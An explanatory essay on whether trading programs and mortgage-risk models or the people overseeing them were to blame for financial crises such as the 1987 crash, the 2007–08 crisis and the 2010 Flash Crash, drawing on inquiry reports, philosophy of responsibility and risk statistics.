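# Blaming technology for failures of human oversight: trading algorithms and mortgage-risk models in financial crises

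## What was automated, who was meant to oversee it, and what responsibility means

Since the 1980s, financial firms have handed a growing share of their work to computers. Some programs buy and sell shares, and others run mathematical models that estimate how risky a loan or bond is. Several times, a market has crashed or a firm has lost a fortune in a morning, and journalists, executives and officials have had to work out how much of the blame belonged to the technology and how much to the people in charge of it.

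Accounts of the 2007–08 financial crisis disagree about whether to blame a mathematical formula. After the crisis, *Wired* magazine ran an article on "The Formula That Killed Wall Street", a charge that Scientific American's *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street* disputes. The formula, the Gaussian copula, estimated how likely many debts were to go bad together. In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress had set up to explain the crisis, attributed it to "human action and inaction" and rejected the idea that "computer models gone haywire" had caused it. The Commission faulted the Federal Reserve for not setting prudent mortgage-lending standards when it had the power to, and the senior managers of the insurer AIG for not knowing the terms of their own company's contracts. This was the majority's view. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial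 crisis panel finds many at fault* noted that the Republican minority released two dissenting reports.

The majority also criticized banks and rating agencies for trusting the models as reliable predictors and too often letting them replace judgment.

### Programs that trade and models that measure

In program trading, a computer sends large orders to buy or sell shares when preset conditions are met, according to the University of Groningen's *Black Monday*. A person writes the rule, but nobody approves the individual orders. Portfolio insurance, popular in the 1980s, was a rule for limiting a fund's losses by selling as prices fell. An execution algorithm splits one big order into many small ones and feeds them to the market. High-frequency traders use programs that place and cancel orders in fractions of a second.

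Many of these programs trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. A stock index future follows the value of a whole index, such as the S&P 500, so a fund can cut its exposure to hundreds of companies by selling one kind of contract. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explained in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that people who think the whole market is overpriced often sell futures first. She said professional traders watch the relationship between futures and shares, and sell shares too when futures drop. A fall in one market therefore reaches the other quickly, with or without computers.

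A risk model only produces a number or a grade, and a person decides what to do about it. The models at issue in 2007–08 dealt largely with mortgage-backed bonds. To make such a bond, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors a claim on the homeowners' monthly payments. Investors then look at the bond's credit rating, a letter grade from an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's for how likely the bond is to be repaid. The highest grade is AAA. According to the Commission, major firms and investors relied on these grades blindly, and some institutions bought securities they had never examined.

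Value at risk is a similar measure for a bank's whole portfolio. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 95% level is $10 million, its model estimates a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million tomorrow. Losses that large would be expected on about one trading day in twenty. The figure doesn't show how much the bank could lose on such a day. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as a single breach.

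### The overseers, and how a system outpaces them

Oversight combines a duty to understand, check and stop an automated process with the practical ability to do so. For a trading program, the duty starts with the trader, who chooses the program and sets its limits on price, size and time. A risk manager caps the trader's positions, auditors check that such controls exist and work, and the board decides how much risk the firm should take. Outside the firm, the exchange can pause trading or cancel trades, and regulators write the rules. For a bond rating, analysts at the rating agency run the model and a committee votes on the grade. Risk managers at the banks and funds that buy the bond must then decide whether to believe the rating, and their auditors, boards and regulators must decide whether that belief is reasonable.

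The stock market plunge of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, illustrates how a system can outpace the people meant to oversee it. The busiest session that investigators studied after the 1987 crash involved a little over 600 million shares in companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange; on 6 May 2010, Schapiro testified, the figure was 10.3 billion. An order in one stock could also trigger orders in other stocks and markets within milliseconds. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that a dedicated team spent three months assembling the share-trading data for that afternoon. People who knew the data warned his staff that nobody could reconstruct events to the millisecond, so the staff mostly worked minute by minute. Berman wondered whether only the most sophisticated firms could still monitor their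 own trading properly.

No trader can veto an order in a millisecond, but people can set limits in advance. The overseers are easier to fault for the limits in place in 2010. US markets already had a circuit breaker, an automatic halt after a steep fall, but the Dow Jones index's 9.16% drop was too small to trigger it. A large sell program in the futures market ran, as Berman put it, without price or time "throttles". People had chosen the circuit breaker's threshold and the program's settings, or had failed to choose better ones. It is harder to judge how far anyone could have foreseen the consequences.

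Overseers also fall behind risk models, but speed has little to do with it, because a mortgage bond can sit on a bank's books for months or years. According to the Commission, overseers in 2007–08 lacked a view of the whole system. Policy makers believed that risk had spread across it when in fact risk had piled up. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking about the exposures that Lehman's derivatives contracts created. The Commission treated this failure to keep up as something people had let happen: "We had allowed the system to race ahead of our ability to protect it". Regulators, it said, had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it.

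### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Arguments about these episodes go wrong most easily over the word "responsible", which has at least three meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He is causally responsible because his action caused the explosion, but he does not seem to deserve blame, so his moral responsibility is in doubt. If gas had been leaking for a week and the landlord knew, the landlord would deserve much of the blame, despite having touched nothing that day. Legal responsibility, meaning liability to a penalty or to pay damages, may lie with someone else. Under strict liability, a court could make the gas company pay for the damage without proof that the company was at fault.

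Like the switch, a trading program can be a cause, even the main cause, of a fall in prices. This does not mean that the program deserves blame, or that nobody does. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces, expressed the ordinary view that "a computer can never be held accountable". The slide's conclusion was that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

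According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions for blaming a person: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known that harm might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Computers complicate all three, but the knowledge condition matters most for finance. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced automated tracking system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The crews of two nearby ships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the *Vincennes*' identification, assuming that its system had better information than they did. An investor who doubts a bond but defers to its AAA rating is in a similar position, and it is not obvious that the deference excuses him.

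The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose the ability to control complex machines directly, a "responsibility gap" opens, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, had offered a less drastic diagnosis in 1996. She thought that people usually did deserve blame for the harms computers caused, but that four barriers kept them from having to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates and revises these barriers.

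The problem of many hands is that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to find anyone responsible. Software has this problem because several teams write separate parts of a program, the program relies on software from elsewhere, and the hardware can fail too. The person whose action set off the harm often did not make the decision that mattered. Mortgage bonds had this problem even without the software, because a broker sold the loan, a lender made it, a bank pooled it, an agency graded the pool and a fund bought the result.

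Nissenbaum uses "bugs" broadly to include errors of modelling and design as well as coding. Programmers tend to describe bugs as natural hazards of any large system, which implies that nobody is at fault. But as tools for catching errors improve, leaving in an error that was once considered unavoidable starts to look like negligence.

The computer becomes a scapegoat when people shift blame to it as if it were a moral agent. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why this is easy to do. The computer is often the most immediate cause of the harm, while the people involved are further removed from it. It also does a job once done by someone who would have had to answer for mistakes. And once investigators have one explanation, they feel less need to look for another.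 Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people may blame the system deliberately or inadvertently.

Ownership without liability describes software companies that claim full property rights in their programs while their licence terms disclaim liability for any damage the programs do. This barrier fits finance least well, because a bank that trades with its own software generally bears its own trading losses. The rating agencies come closer to the pattern, since they sold ratings on bonds that other people held.

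In their 2022 paper, Cooper and colleagues kept all four barriers but widened the idea of accountability behind them. For Nissenbaum, accountability meant stepping forward to answer for a harm. Cooper and colleagues added a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes explanations to a "forum" that can question, judge and perhaps punish the actor. Applying this definition requires settling who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A court is a forum, and so is a commission of inquiry, even one without power to punish.

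The paper's other change concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. More people are involved, because developers build on models that other companies have trained. Trade secrecy can keep independent auditors out. Companies can also blame the user for an accident, which is close to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

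A stated error rate also makes errors easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its makers can dismiss each missed tumour as one of the expected 6%, although people decided that 94% was good enough. The same excuse was available in finance long before machine learning. A value-at-risk model at the 95% level has a stated failure rate, so a manager can describe a ruinous day as one of the exceptions the model allowed for, even though people chose the level and decided how much money to risk on it.

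When so many people contributed to a harm that blame is hard to assign, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever was best placed to prevent it. Victims then get compensation even if fault is never settled.

### The episodes and what people first blamed

In 1987 people immediately suspected computers. IEEE Spectrum's *How computers helped stampede the stock market* (1987) records that analysts were already pointing at program trading two trading days before the crash, though the magazine's subtitle added that "the machines only did what they were told". A *Washington Post* headline, which Stanford University's *Case Study* calls typical, blamed "Anxieties And Computerized Trading". The wider public gave other explanations in polling that Gallup has republished, where 15% blamed President Reagan's handling of the budget and trade deficits and 14% pointed to tension in the Persian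 Gulf.

Blame for the 2010 fall in the Dow shifted within hours. VentureBeat recounted that day that early reports pointed to the government of Greece, then in a debt crisis, before the television channel CNBC reported that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million". iTnews' *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses* attributed this supposed human mistake to the computer. According to the Australian news site Crikey, the New York Stock Exchange blamed computerised trading. Regulators discounted the typing story two days later. In 2022, a trader at the bank Citigroup did make a typing error, entering $444 billion instead of $58 million when selling shares. Fortune (2024) reports that nobody noticed for 15 minutes.

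| Date | Technology | Size of loss | What early accounts blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1987 ("Black Monday") | Program trading, including portfolio insurance | Dow Jones index down 508 points, or 22.6%, in a day | Investors' anxieties and computerised trading |
| 2007–08 | Models for rating mortgage-backed securities, including the Gaussian copula | Hundreds of billions of dollars on mortgages and related securities | Many things; by early 2009, a formula |
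| 6 May 2010 ("Flash Crash") | Execution algorithms and high-frequency trading | Dow down 9.16% at its low and 3.2% at the close | Greece, a typing error, then computerised trading |
| 1 August 2012 (Knight Capital, a US trading firm) | Order-routing software | More than $400 million for the firm | A "technology issue", in the firm's words |
| First half of 2012 (JPMorgan, a US bank) | A value-at-risk model | About $6 billion for the bank | The bank's own strategy and poor monitoring |
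| May 2022 (Citigroup) | Order-entry software and its controls | $48 million for the bank | A trader's typing error |

The last column varies more than we would expect if institutions blamed technology by habit. JPMorgan's chief executive blamed the bank's own people, and in 2022 the first suspect was a trader. Not all official inquiries put the blame on people alone. The presidential task force on the 1987 crash concluded that portfolio insurance had contributed to it, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

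Writers on these events have drawn three broad conclusions. The first is that the technology caused the damage, because automated selling or a faulty formula led to far larger losses than people would have produced without it. The second is that people failed and used the technology as an excuse, since they had the power to act and either knew of the dangers or could have known. The third, which draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident", is that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail badly even when no single part or person is at fault.

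## The view that the technology caused the damage

People who blame the technology think the losses would have been far smaller without it. Few of them think a program or a formula deserves blame as a person does. Brad Miller, a Democratic congressman, made the case against financial models when he opened a hearing in September 2009. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (2010), he said that mathematicians had built risk models that convinced their bosses new products were "infallibly safe", and that the bosses had then spread this faith to regulators. He thought the models concealed risks and may even have encouraged them.

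The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues made a similar case against trading programs in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao et al., 2013). They argued that faster trading does more than speed markets up, because markets start to behave in a new way once "humans lose the ability to intervene in real time".

### Four arguments and what each assumes

The most familiar argument concerns speed. Johnson's group searched stock prices for jumps and falls too quick for anyone to react to. According to Christian Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, they borrowed a definition that counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and lost more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, which Borch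 calculates is about 14 per trading day.

This establishes that prices can move faster than people can react. The argument holds only if the movements also did real harm and a person with more time would have prevented it. Most of these events were tiny and brief. Golub, Keane and Poon traced most of them to a type of order that market regulations provided for, which would make the people who wrote the regulations part of the cause.

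A second argument is that technology leads firms to make the same mistakes together. Johnson explained in *Researchers find sudden rise* (2013) that there are "relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do", which makes many programs likely to do the same thing and form a "cyber mob". Risk models can have the same effect more slowly. According to VoxEU's *Why bank risk models failed*, critics had warned years earlier that building such models into bank supervision would lead banks into disaster together. If every bank's model rates an asset as safe, the banks all buy it, which makes it dangerous because they will all want to sell it at once.

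The argument only works if people without the shared program or model would have disagreed more. That isn't obvious, since investors copied one another during the Dutch tulip mania of 1637 without any software.

The third argument is that reducing a complicated risk to one number encourages people to take more risk. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, testified at Miller's hearing that people act on a number even after someone tells them it is random. He cited experiments in which German judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence. Judges who rolled high numbers gave sentences 50% longer, unaware of the influence. Taleb thought value at risk had a similar effect on banks, which borrowed more because they believed they had measured their worst losses. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks use such models to justify holding less capital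 against losses. Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers were among the banks that had asked for the change, and Miller pointed out that none of the three still existed.

Taleb concluded that no number would be better than a bad one. But the dice experiments show only that irrelevant numbers sway people, and a banker with no number still has to guess. The economist Philippe Jorion, who had debated Taleb in 1997, argued that calculating value at risk forces a bank to look at its exposures and set up a proper system for managing them, which may be as useful as the figure.

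Finally, one round of selling can force another. Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at several Wall Street firms, described this cycle at the same hearing. It starts with a shock to a market in which many investors have bought the same assets with borrowed money. As prices fall, they must sell to meet their lenders' demands, which pushes prices down further and forces more of them to sell. When they run out of buyers in that market, they sell what they own in others, and prices fall there too.

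Bookstaber's cycle can happen without computers. Automation adds to it when a program treats a falling price as its signal to sell, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. Blaming the program means assuming that a person would have stopped sooner or sold less. But programs can also be set to stop. According to the official report that Borch cites, a significant number of automated traders withdrew from the market on 6 May 2010 because their owners had set them to do so in highly volatile conditions. This didn't necessarily help, because they stopped buying as well as selling.

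### What Salmon wrote about Li's formula

The best-known attempt to blame a formula is *Recipe for Disaster*, the financial journalist Felix Salmon's cover story for *Wired* in February 2009. The lines above the article said that one of Wall Street's mathematical methods had "devastated the global economy", and a caption beside the formula read "Here's what killed your 401(k)", meaning the reader's pension savings. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) attributes the article's famous headline to the magazine's editors, but Salmon himself wrote that the formula would go down in history as "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis.

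In his account, investors wanted to buy pools of debt but could not tell how likely the debts were to default together. In 2000 David X. Li, a statistician then at JPMorgan, published a way to estimate this as a single correlation number, using market prices instead of scarce records of past defaults. Banks and rating agencies could then assess almost any collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of debts cut into slices that bear losses in order. The market for CDOs grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. But the prices used to estimate the correlation went back less than a decade, a period in which house prices had soared, so the debts seemed unlikely to default together. When house prices fell across the country, many of them defaulted at the same time.

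Despite its headline, much of the article is about people. Salmon wrote that the damage was "foreseeable and, in fact, foreseen". Banks regularly asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, to explain the formula, and every time he warned them that it was unsuitable for valuing assets or managing risk. The big investment decisions were made not by the mathematicians who might have understood the formula's weaknesses, but by their managers, who could understand a single number but not the models. Salmon wrote that they "didn't know, or didn't ask" where all the risk had gone, and that they were making too much money to stop.

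Li himself had warned about the model. Salmon took his warnings from a *Wall Street Journal* article, *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors* (Whitehouse, 2005), which quoted Li as saying that the most dangerous part was "when people believe everything coming out of it". Li was talking about corporate debt. In May 2005, hedge funds had lost hundreds of millions of dollars after a rating agency downgraded General Motors. They had used the model to balance one bet against another, assuming that the costs of insuring the companies in a pool against default would move together. Instead, the cost jumped for General Motors and Ford and barely changed for most of the others. Whitehouse judged that this "wasn't really the fault of the model", because users could have adjusted the assumption, and some had not.

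Salmon made a similar argument about the larger crisis. The day after his article appeared, an interviewer asked him whether the fault lay with Li or with how Wall Street had used the formula. "The fault is really with Wall Street," he replied in Marketplace's *Did math formula cause financial crisis?* (2009). He said that if only a few people had used it, they would have lost money and the system would have survived, but everyone used it. This is the argument about shared errors, in which the formula can be a cause of the crisis while its users are to blame.

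Readers could take the article as blaming either the formula or the people who used it. In the supercomputing publication HPCwire, Feldman's *Quants Gone Wild* (2009) summarised it as an account of how one formula had undermined an industry. A day earlier, The Dish's *Fiasco* (2009) had praised it as a story of "self-interest and blindness and greed". The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Wired and the Math Formula of Doom* (2009) noted that Salmon did not blame Li, and applauded *Wired* for putting such a difficult subject on its cover. The article also won an award from the American Statistical Association. The introduction to a 2012 reprint of Salmon's *The formula that killed Wall Street* (2009) blamed the "laziness and greed" of the mathematicians and their managers, and a line on the reprint's opening page called the formula "misunderstood and misused".

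Some mathematicians objected. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, called it untenable to put much of the blame on a model, or to suggest that few people had known its limits. They wrote that, at worst, a misuse of mathematics had "partly contributed" to the crisis. They still considered the formula too simple for the job. MacKenzie and Spears, who drew on 114 interviews with people in or around the market, concluded that Salmon's argument needed qualifying but that the formula was "implicated". They also pointed out that the Gaussian copula is a family of models that different people developed for different purposes, so calling it "the formula" is a simplification.

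### Taleb's charge that the method could never have worked

Taleb rejected the view that the trouble was misuse and that more careful people could have used the Gaussian copula safely. He told Salmon that the model "never worked" and that "anything that relies on correlation is charlatanism", because the past cannot prepare anyone for a day when everything falls at once.

He gave his reasons more fully at the House Committee on Science and Technology hearing, where he criticized value at risk. The rarer an event is, the less data there is for estimating its probability. In finance the rarest events also do the most damage, so a risk model is least reliable for the events that matter most. In his view, switching to a different model doesn't help, because the information doesn't exist. He said that as a trader in the early 1990s he had seen value at risk understate losses a hundredfold, as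 when a trader arranged his positions to lose no more than $100,000 and then lost $10 million. Worse, there was no way to know how large the next error would be.

Bookstaber agreed that value at risk fails in a crisis, but he wanted to keep it for ordinary days and study crises separately. British regulators were also undecided. One section of *The Turner Review* (2009), their report on the crisis, has the heading "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths", which Donnelly and Embrechts cited as an example of the accusations against their field. The full heading also includes the question of whether the deficiencies were fixable or inherent. *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models* lists short data periods and the underestimation of rare, severe events among the specific complaints. A bank can fix the first problem by using more data, but if Taleb is right, it can never be sure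 it has fixed the second.

Taleb's argument about rare events seems to me hard to answer, but it doesn't let anyone off.

Someone still had to choose the method and rely on it. Taleb himself blamed regulators for ignoring traders who knew its defects. He also blamed a bonus system that let a trader collect eleven bonuses before one loss wiped out the profits that had earned them.

### How the Flash Crash became a story about machines

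Borch studied why people blame technology by examining how journalists and academics turned the events of 6 May 2010 into a story with a name and a meaning.

The steepest part of the fall began at 2:41 in the afternoon and lasted less than five minutes. At 2:58, with prices already recovering, CNBC published an online article describing a sell-off that was "feeding on itself". The *Wall Street Journal*'s market blog published its first posts on the fall at 3:22, 3:46 and 4:00. They contained only questions about whether computerised trading, a technical glitch or a typing error was to blame. At 4:15 a *Journal* writer used the phrase "Flash Crash" in a headline, a name that conveyed both the speed of the fall and a suspicion about who was behind it. By 5:04 the blog was reporting that the name had caught on, and noted its echo of "flash trading", a controversial part of electronic trading.

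Borch thinks the story lasted because it combined two old fears. One is that machines will get out of control in ways people cannot understand. The other is that individuals in a crowd will lose their judgment and follow it, which sociologists had written about since the late nineteenth century. In accounts of the Flash Crash, the crowd was made up of algorithms. In his bestseller *Flash Boys*, the journalist Michael Lewis compared the event to a snowball that caused a deadly avalanche.

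The lasting economic effects, by contrast, look small. Prices rebounded within minutes, and exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades. When the asset manager BlackRock surveyed 380 financial advisers, most reported minimal effects. Schapiro offered a hypothetical estimate that individual investors lost over $200 million through orders that sold automatically once a price fell below a set level, which is little compared with the trillion dollars that briefly vanished. Trading also became more expensive for at least two weeks, and some investors stayed away for months, but researchers could not separate these effects from those of the Greek debt crisis.

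Borch also interviewed about 30 people in the industry, mostly in 2016, and none of them remembered the crash as a catastrophe. One trader preferred to talk about the "Flash Recovery", which he credited to the same algorithms. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since people who make a living from automated trading have reason to think it is safe. But someone who built trading systems at a large bank worried about machine-learning programs whose decisions traders could not understand.

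Journalists raised suspicions about computers within the hour, while the SEC's staff would need three months just to assemble the trading data. This is good evidence that the suspicion did not depend on knowing what had happened. It could still have been correct, even though it came before the evidence and the fear behind it was old. Borch says he was not trying to establish what happened that day. The quick recovery does not settle what caused the fall either, because a malfunction can be brief and do no lasting damage.

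### What would have happened without the technology

To show that the technology caused the damage, its critics must show that the same people, with the same incentives, would have done less harm without it. Taleb's own history of banking makes that harder to show. He told Congress that banks had three times lost everything they had ever earned, first in 1982, when their loans to Latin America went bad. By his account, value at risk arrived about a decade later. Banks could evidently suffer ruinous losses without it, so critics of the model have to argue that it made the losses of 2008 larger.

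The case against Li's formula faces a similar difficulty. Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told Salmon that the agencies had not allowed for a fall in house prices because, if they had, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO". This could mean that the choice of model mattered enormously, because a more cautious one would have ended the business. It could also mean that the agencies would have rejected any model that threatened the business and, without Li's formula, would have found another lenient one. MacKenzie and Spears give some support to the second reading, noting that banks urgently needed to value CDOs and that related models existed before Li's.

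Comparing the 2010 crash with the 1987 crash cannot show how people behave without trading programs, because computers were also selling in 1987, under the rules of portfolio insurance. Defenders of high-frequency trading make this comparison when they point out that the market fell much further in 1987 and stayed down for weeks or months, and Borch calls 1987 an "analog" crash. A better test would compare markets with and without automated selling during the same decline.

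## The view that people failed and the technology served as an excuse

Someone who thinks that people failed and used the technology as an excuse can still accept that a formula or a trading program made the losses larger. The argument depends on what the people in charge knew and had the power to do, so it doesn't require guessing how markets would have behaved without computers.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave this view its most official backing. They rejected "computer models gone haywire" as the cause of the crisis. They also called the crisis avoidable, answering the many people on Wall Street and in Washington who said that nobody could have foreseen or prevented it.

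### Why the majority called the crisis avoidable

Part of the majority's case was that the warning signs were visible. Risky lending had grown very rapidly, household mortgage debt had risen sharply, and reports of predatory lending were widespread. Some firms also had warnings of their own, and nobody needed a better model to act on any of these signs. Executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and less than a year later that some could mean "financial and reputational catastrophe" for the company, but they kept making them. Financial institutions that bought loans to package into bonds checked samples and learned that a significant share fell below the required standards. They sold the bonds anyway, and the Commission found that the prospectuses it reviewed left this out.

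The Commission also argued that regulators had failed to use their powers. It said the SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup. Where regulators lacked authority, the Commission said, they could have asked for it.

The majority listed "flawed computer models" among the reasons for the breakdown at Moody's, alongside pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and a shortage of resources despite record profits. Too often, they wrote, "risk management became risk justification". On this account, a bad model is part of the human failure, because people kept using it while it produced the results they wanted.

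They also conceded that senior officials had not realised that a collapse in house prices could threaten the whole financial system. "Avoidable" therefore has to mean that people could have stopped the bad loans from piling up, not that they saw the panic of 2008 coming.

### What the dissenters disputed

Six of the Commission's ten members wrote the majority report, and all six were Democratic appointees, according to Courthouse News. Three of the four Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, objected in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* to the idea that stricter American regulation would have prevented the crisis. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too, and large banks failed in European countries, many of which had stricter rules. The three wanted an explanation that fit both the United States and Europe, and theirs began with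 cheap money flowing in from China and the oil exporters. Thomas told Congress that each of the ten causes they named was necessary and that together they were sufficient.

If every cause was necessary, removing any one of the ten would have prevented the crisis. One of them was that managers held too little capital for the risks they took. By the dissenters' own logic, then, the crisis was avoidable, though American regulators might not have been able to prevent it alone.

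Hennessey and colleagues sided with the majority on technology. In reply to people who had blamed complicated securities such as CDOs, they assigned responsibility "to the people and institutions rather than to the financial instruments they used". They called the risk management at some of the largest firms "appallingly bad".

In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011), the fourth Republican appointee, blamed government housing policy. He argued that this policy had produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and that there would have been no crisis without the policy. The commissioners disagreed bitterly about which people were at fault, but none of the three statements presented a computer model as the main cause.

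### Perrow's argument that the meltdown was no accident

In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Charles Perrow (2010) argued that the behaviour of key people caused the financial crisis, and that they knew they were imposing great risks on their firms, their clients and society. His own theory of normal accidents is about failures without a culprit, and the crisis seemed to fit it. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly connected, but he did not consider the crisis a normal accident.

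He also rejected other sociologists' more sympathetic explanation that bankers had absorbed the ideas and habits of their time and become victims of them. In his view, financial elites had shaped those ideas and changed the rules to serve themselves, "fully aware that this could harm their firms, clients, and the public". He argued that complexity "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive".

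Perrow's argument is more credible because it meant giving up the most famous example his theory could have had. But he described his evidence as anecdotal: a decade of deregulation, the conduct of politicians, officials and firms, and the many warnings. He was milder in the abstract of a talk, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks*, where he called explanations based on systems and culture "valuable but incomplete".

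Some of the Commission's findings are also hard to reconcile with "fully aware". Merrill Lynch's top managers were surprised to learn how much the firm held in supposedly "super-safe" mortgage securities, which then lost billions. Citigroup's chief executive testified that because mortgage bonds were highly rated, even a huge holding of them would "not in any way have excited my attention". Managers who knew their bonds were bad would presumably have sold them all.

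Perrow could reply that executives can do well while their firms do badly. The majority described pay systems that offered huge rewards if a bet succeeded and limited losses if it failed. Such systems give executives a motive to take risks knowingly, but don't prove that they understood the risks.

### A test for the excuse

The three usual conditions for blame suggest that blaming a model or a computer, as these statements do, excuses someone only if they lacked the authority to act, the information to see that action was needed, or the time to act before the damage. If they had all three, the excuse fails, even if everything they said about the technology was true.

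The test doesn't show whether the speaker was sincere. People can offer a bad excuse in good faith.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, had to explain why the bank's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since January. He said Goldman had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

A standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. If a fund's average daily return is about zero and the standard deviation is 1%, a day on which it loses 25% is a 25-standard-deviation day. Risk models often assume that returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Under that assumption, the chance of a loss at least *k* standard deviations from the average is, for large *k*, roughly

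e^(−k²/2) ÷ (k × √(2π))

Because *k* is squared, the probability shrinks extremely fast as the loss grows. For *k* = 25, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one such day every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years with 250 trading days in a year. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the same waiting time.

| Daily loss, in standard deviations | How often to expect a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
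| 2 | One trading day in 44 |
| 3 | One day in 3 years |
| 5 | One day in 14,000 years |
| 7 | One day in 3 billion years |
| 10 | One day in 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | One day in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Viniar had reported several 25-standard-deviation days. Commentators at the time said such a day should happen once in 100,000 years. That was too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰, as Dowd and colleagues pointed out, which makes the correct figure about 10¹³⁵ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Dowd and colleagues compared the odds to winning a £2.5 million lottery 21 or 22 times in a row on £1 tickets.

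If an event that was practically impossible under a model happens anyway, the model was probably wrong. Suppose a risk manager had put the chance that the model was wrong at one in a billion, and that, if it was wrong, a loss this large would come once a century. After one day with such a loss, the odds that the model was wrong would be about 10¹²⁴ to one.

Taleb makes the same argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called their losses a "10 sigma" event, meaning one 10 standard deviations from the average, and thought this cleared them of incompetence. Taleb replies that when a model makes actual losses look that improbable, the losses are evidence that the model is wrong.

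A model can produce a figure like Viniar's 25 standard deviations in ordinary ways. It may have been fitted to data from an unusually quiet period. If the true standard deviation was ten times the estimate, the loss was only 2.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution puts at about one day in 160. The normal distribution may also be the wrong choice. Under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard alternative that allows for more extreme days, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years. That is rare, but often enough that a bank could sensibly plan for it. Dowd and colleagues thought the choice of distribution made no practical difference, because the probability would still be tiny if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, but the t-distribution increases it by much more than that.

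Another, simpler reason to doubt the figure was Salmon's observation in *One Question for David Viniar* that the markets had been volatile but nothing looked "outrageously unprecedented".

Viniar cited a model's output as evidence of how extreme the market had been, which makes the losses sound like terrible luck, but he didn't blame a computer. If anyone offers this as an excuse, Goldman fails the test, because it had authority over its own models and years to check them. The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management had also already shown the industry that calling a loss a "10 sigma" event was a weak defence.

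### Greenspan and the regulators

Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, called the crisis a "once in a century credit tsunami" when he testified to Congress on 23 October 2008 (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2010). He said that the "whole intellectual edifice" of modern risk management had collapsed because the data in the models generally covered only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria". He added that if banks had fitted the models to periods of stress, they would have had to hold far more capital.

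This is a reasonable criticism of the models, but people had chosen the data, and supervisors could have objected. Greenspan also said that the core of the problem was investors' demand for subprime securities, which unrealistic credit ratings had encouraged.

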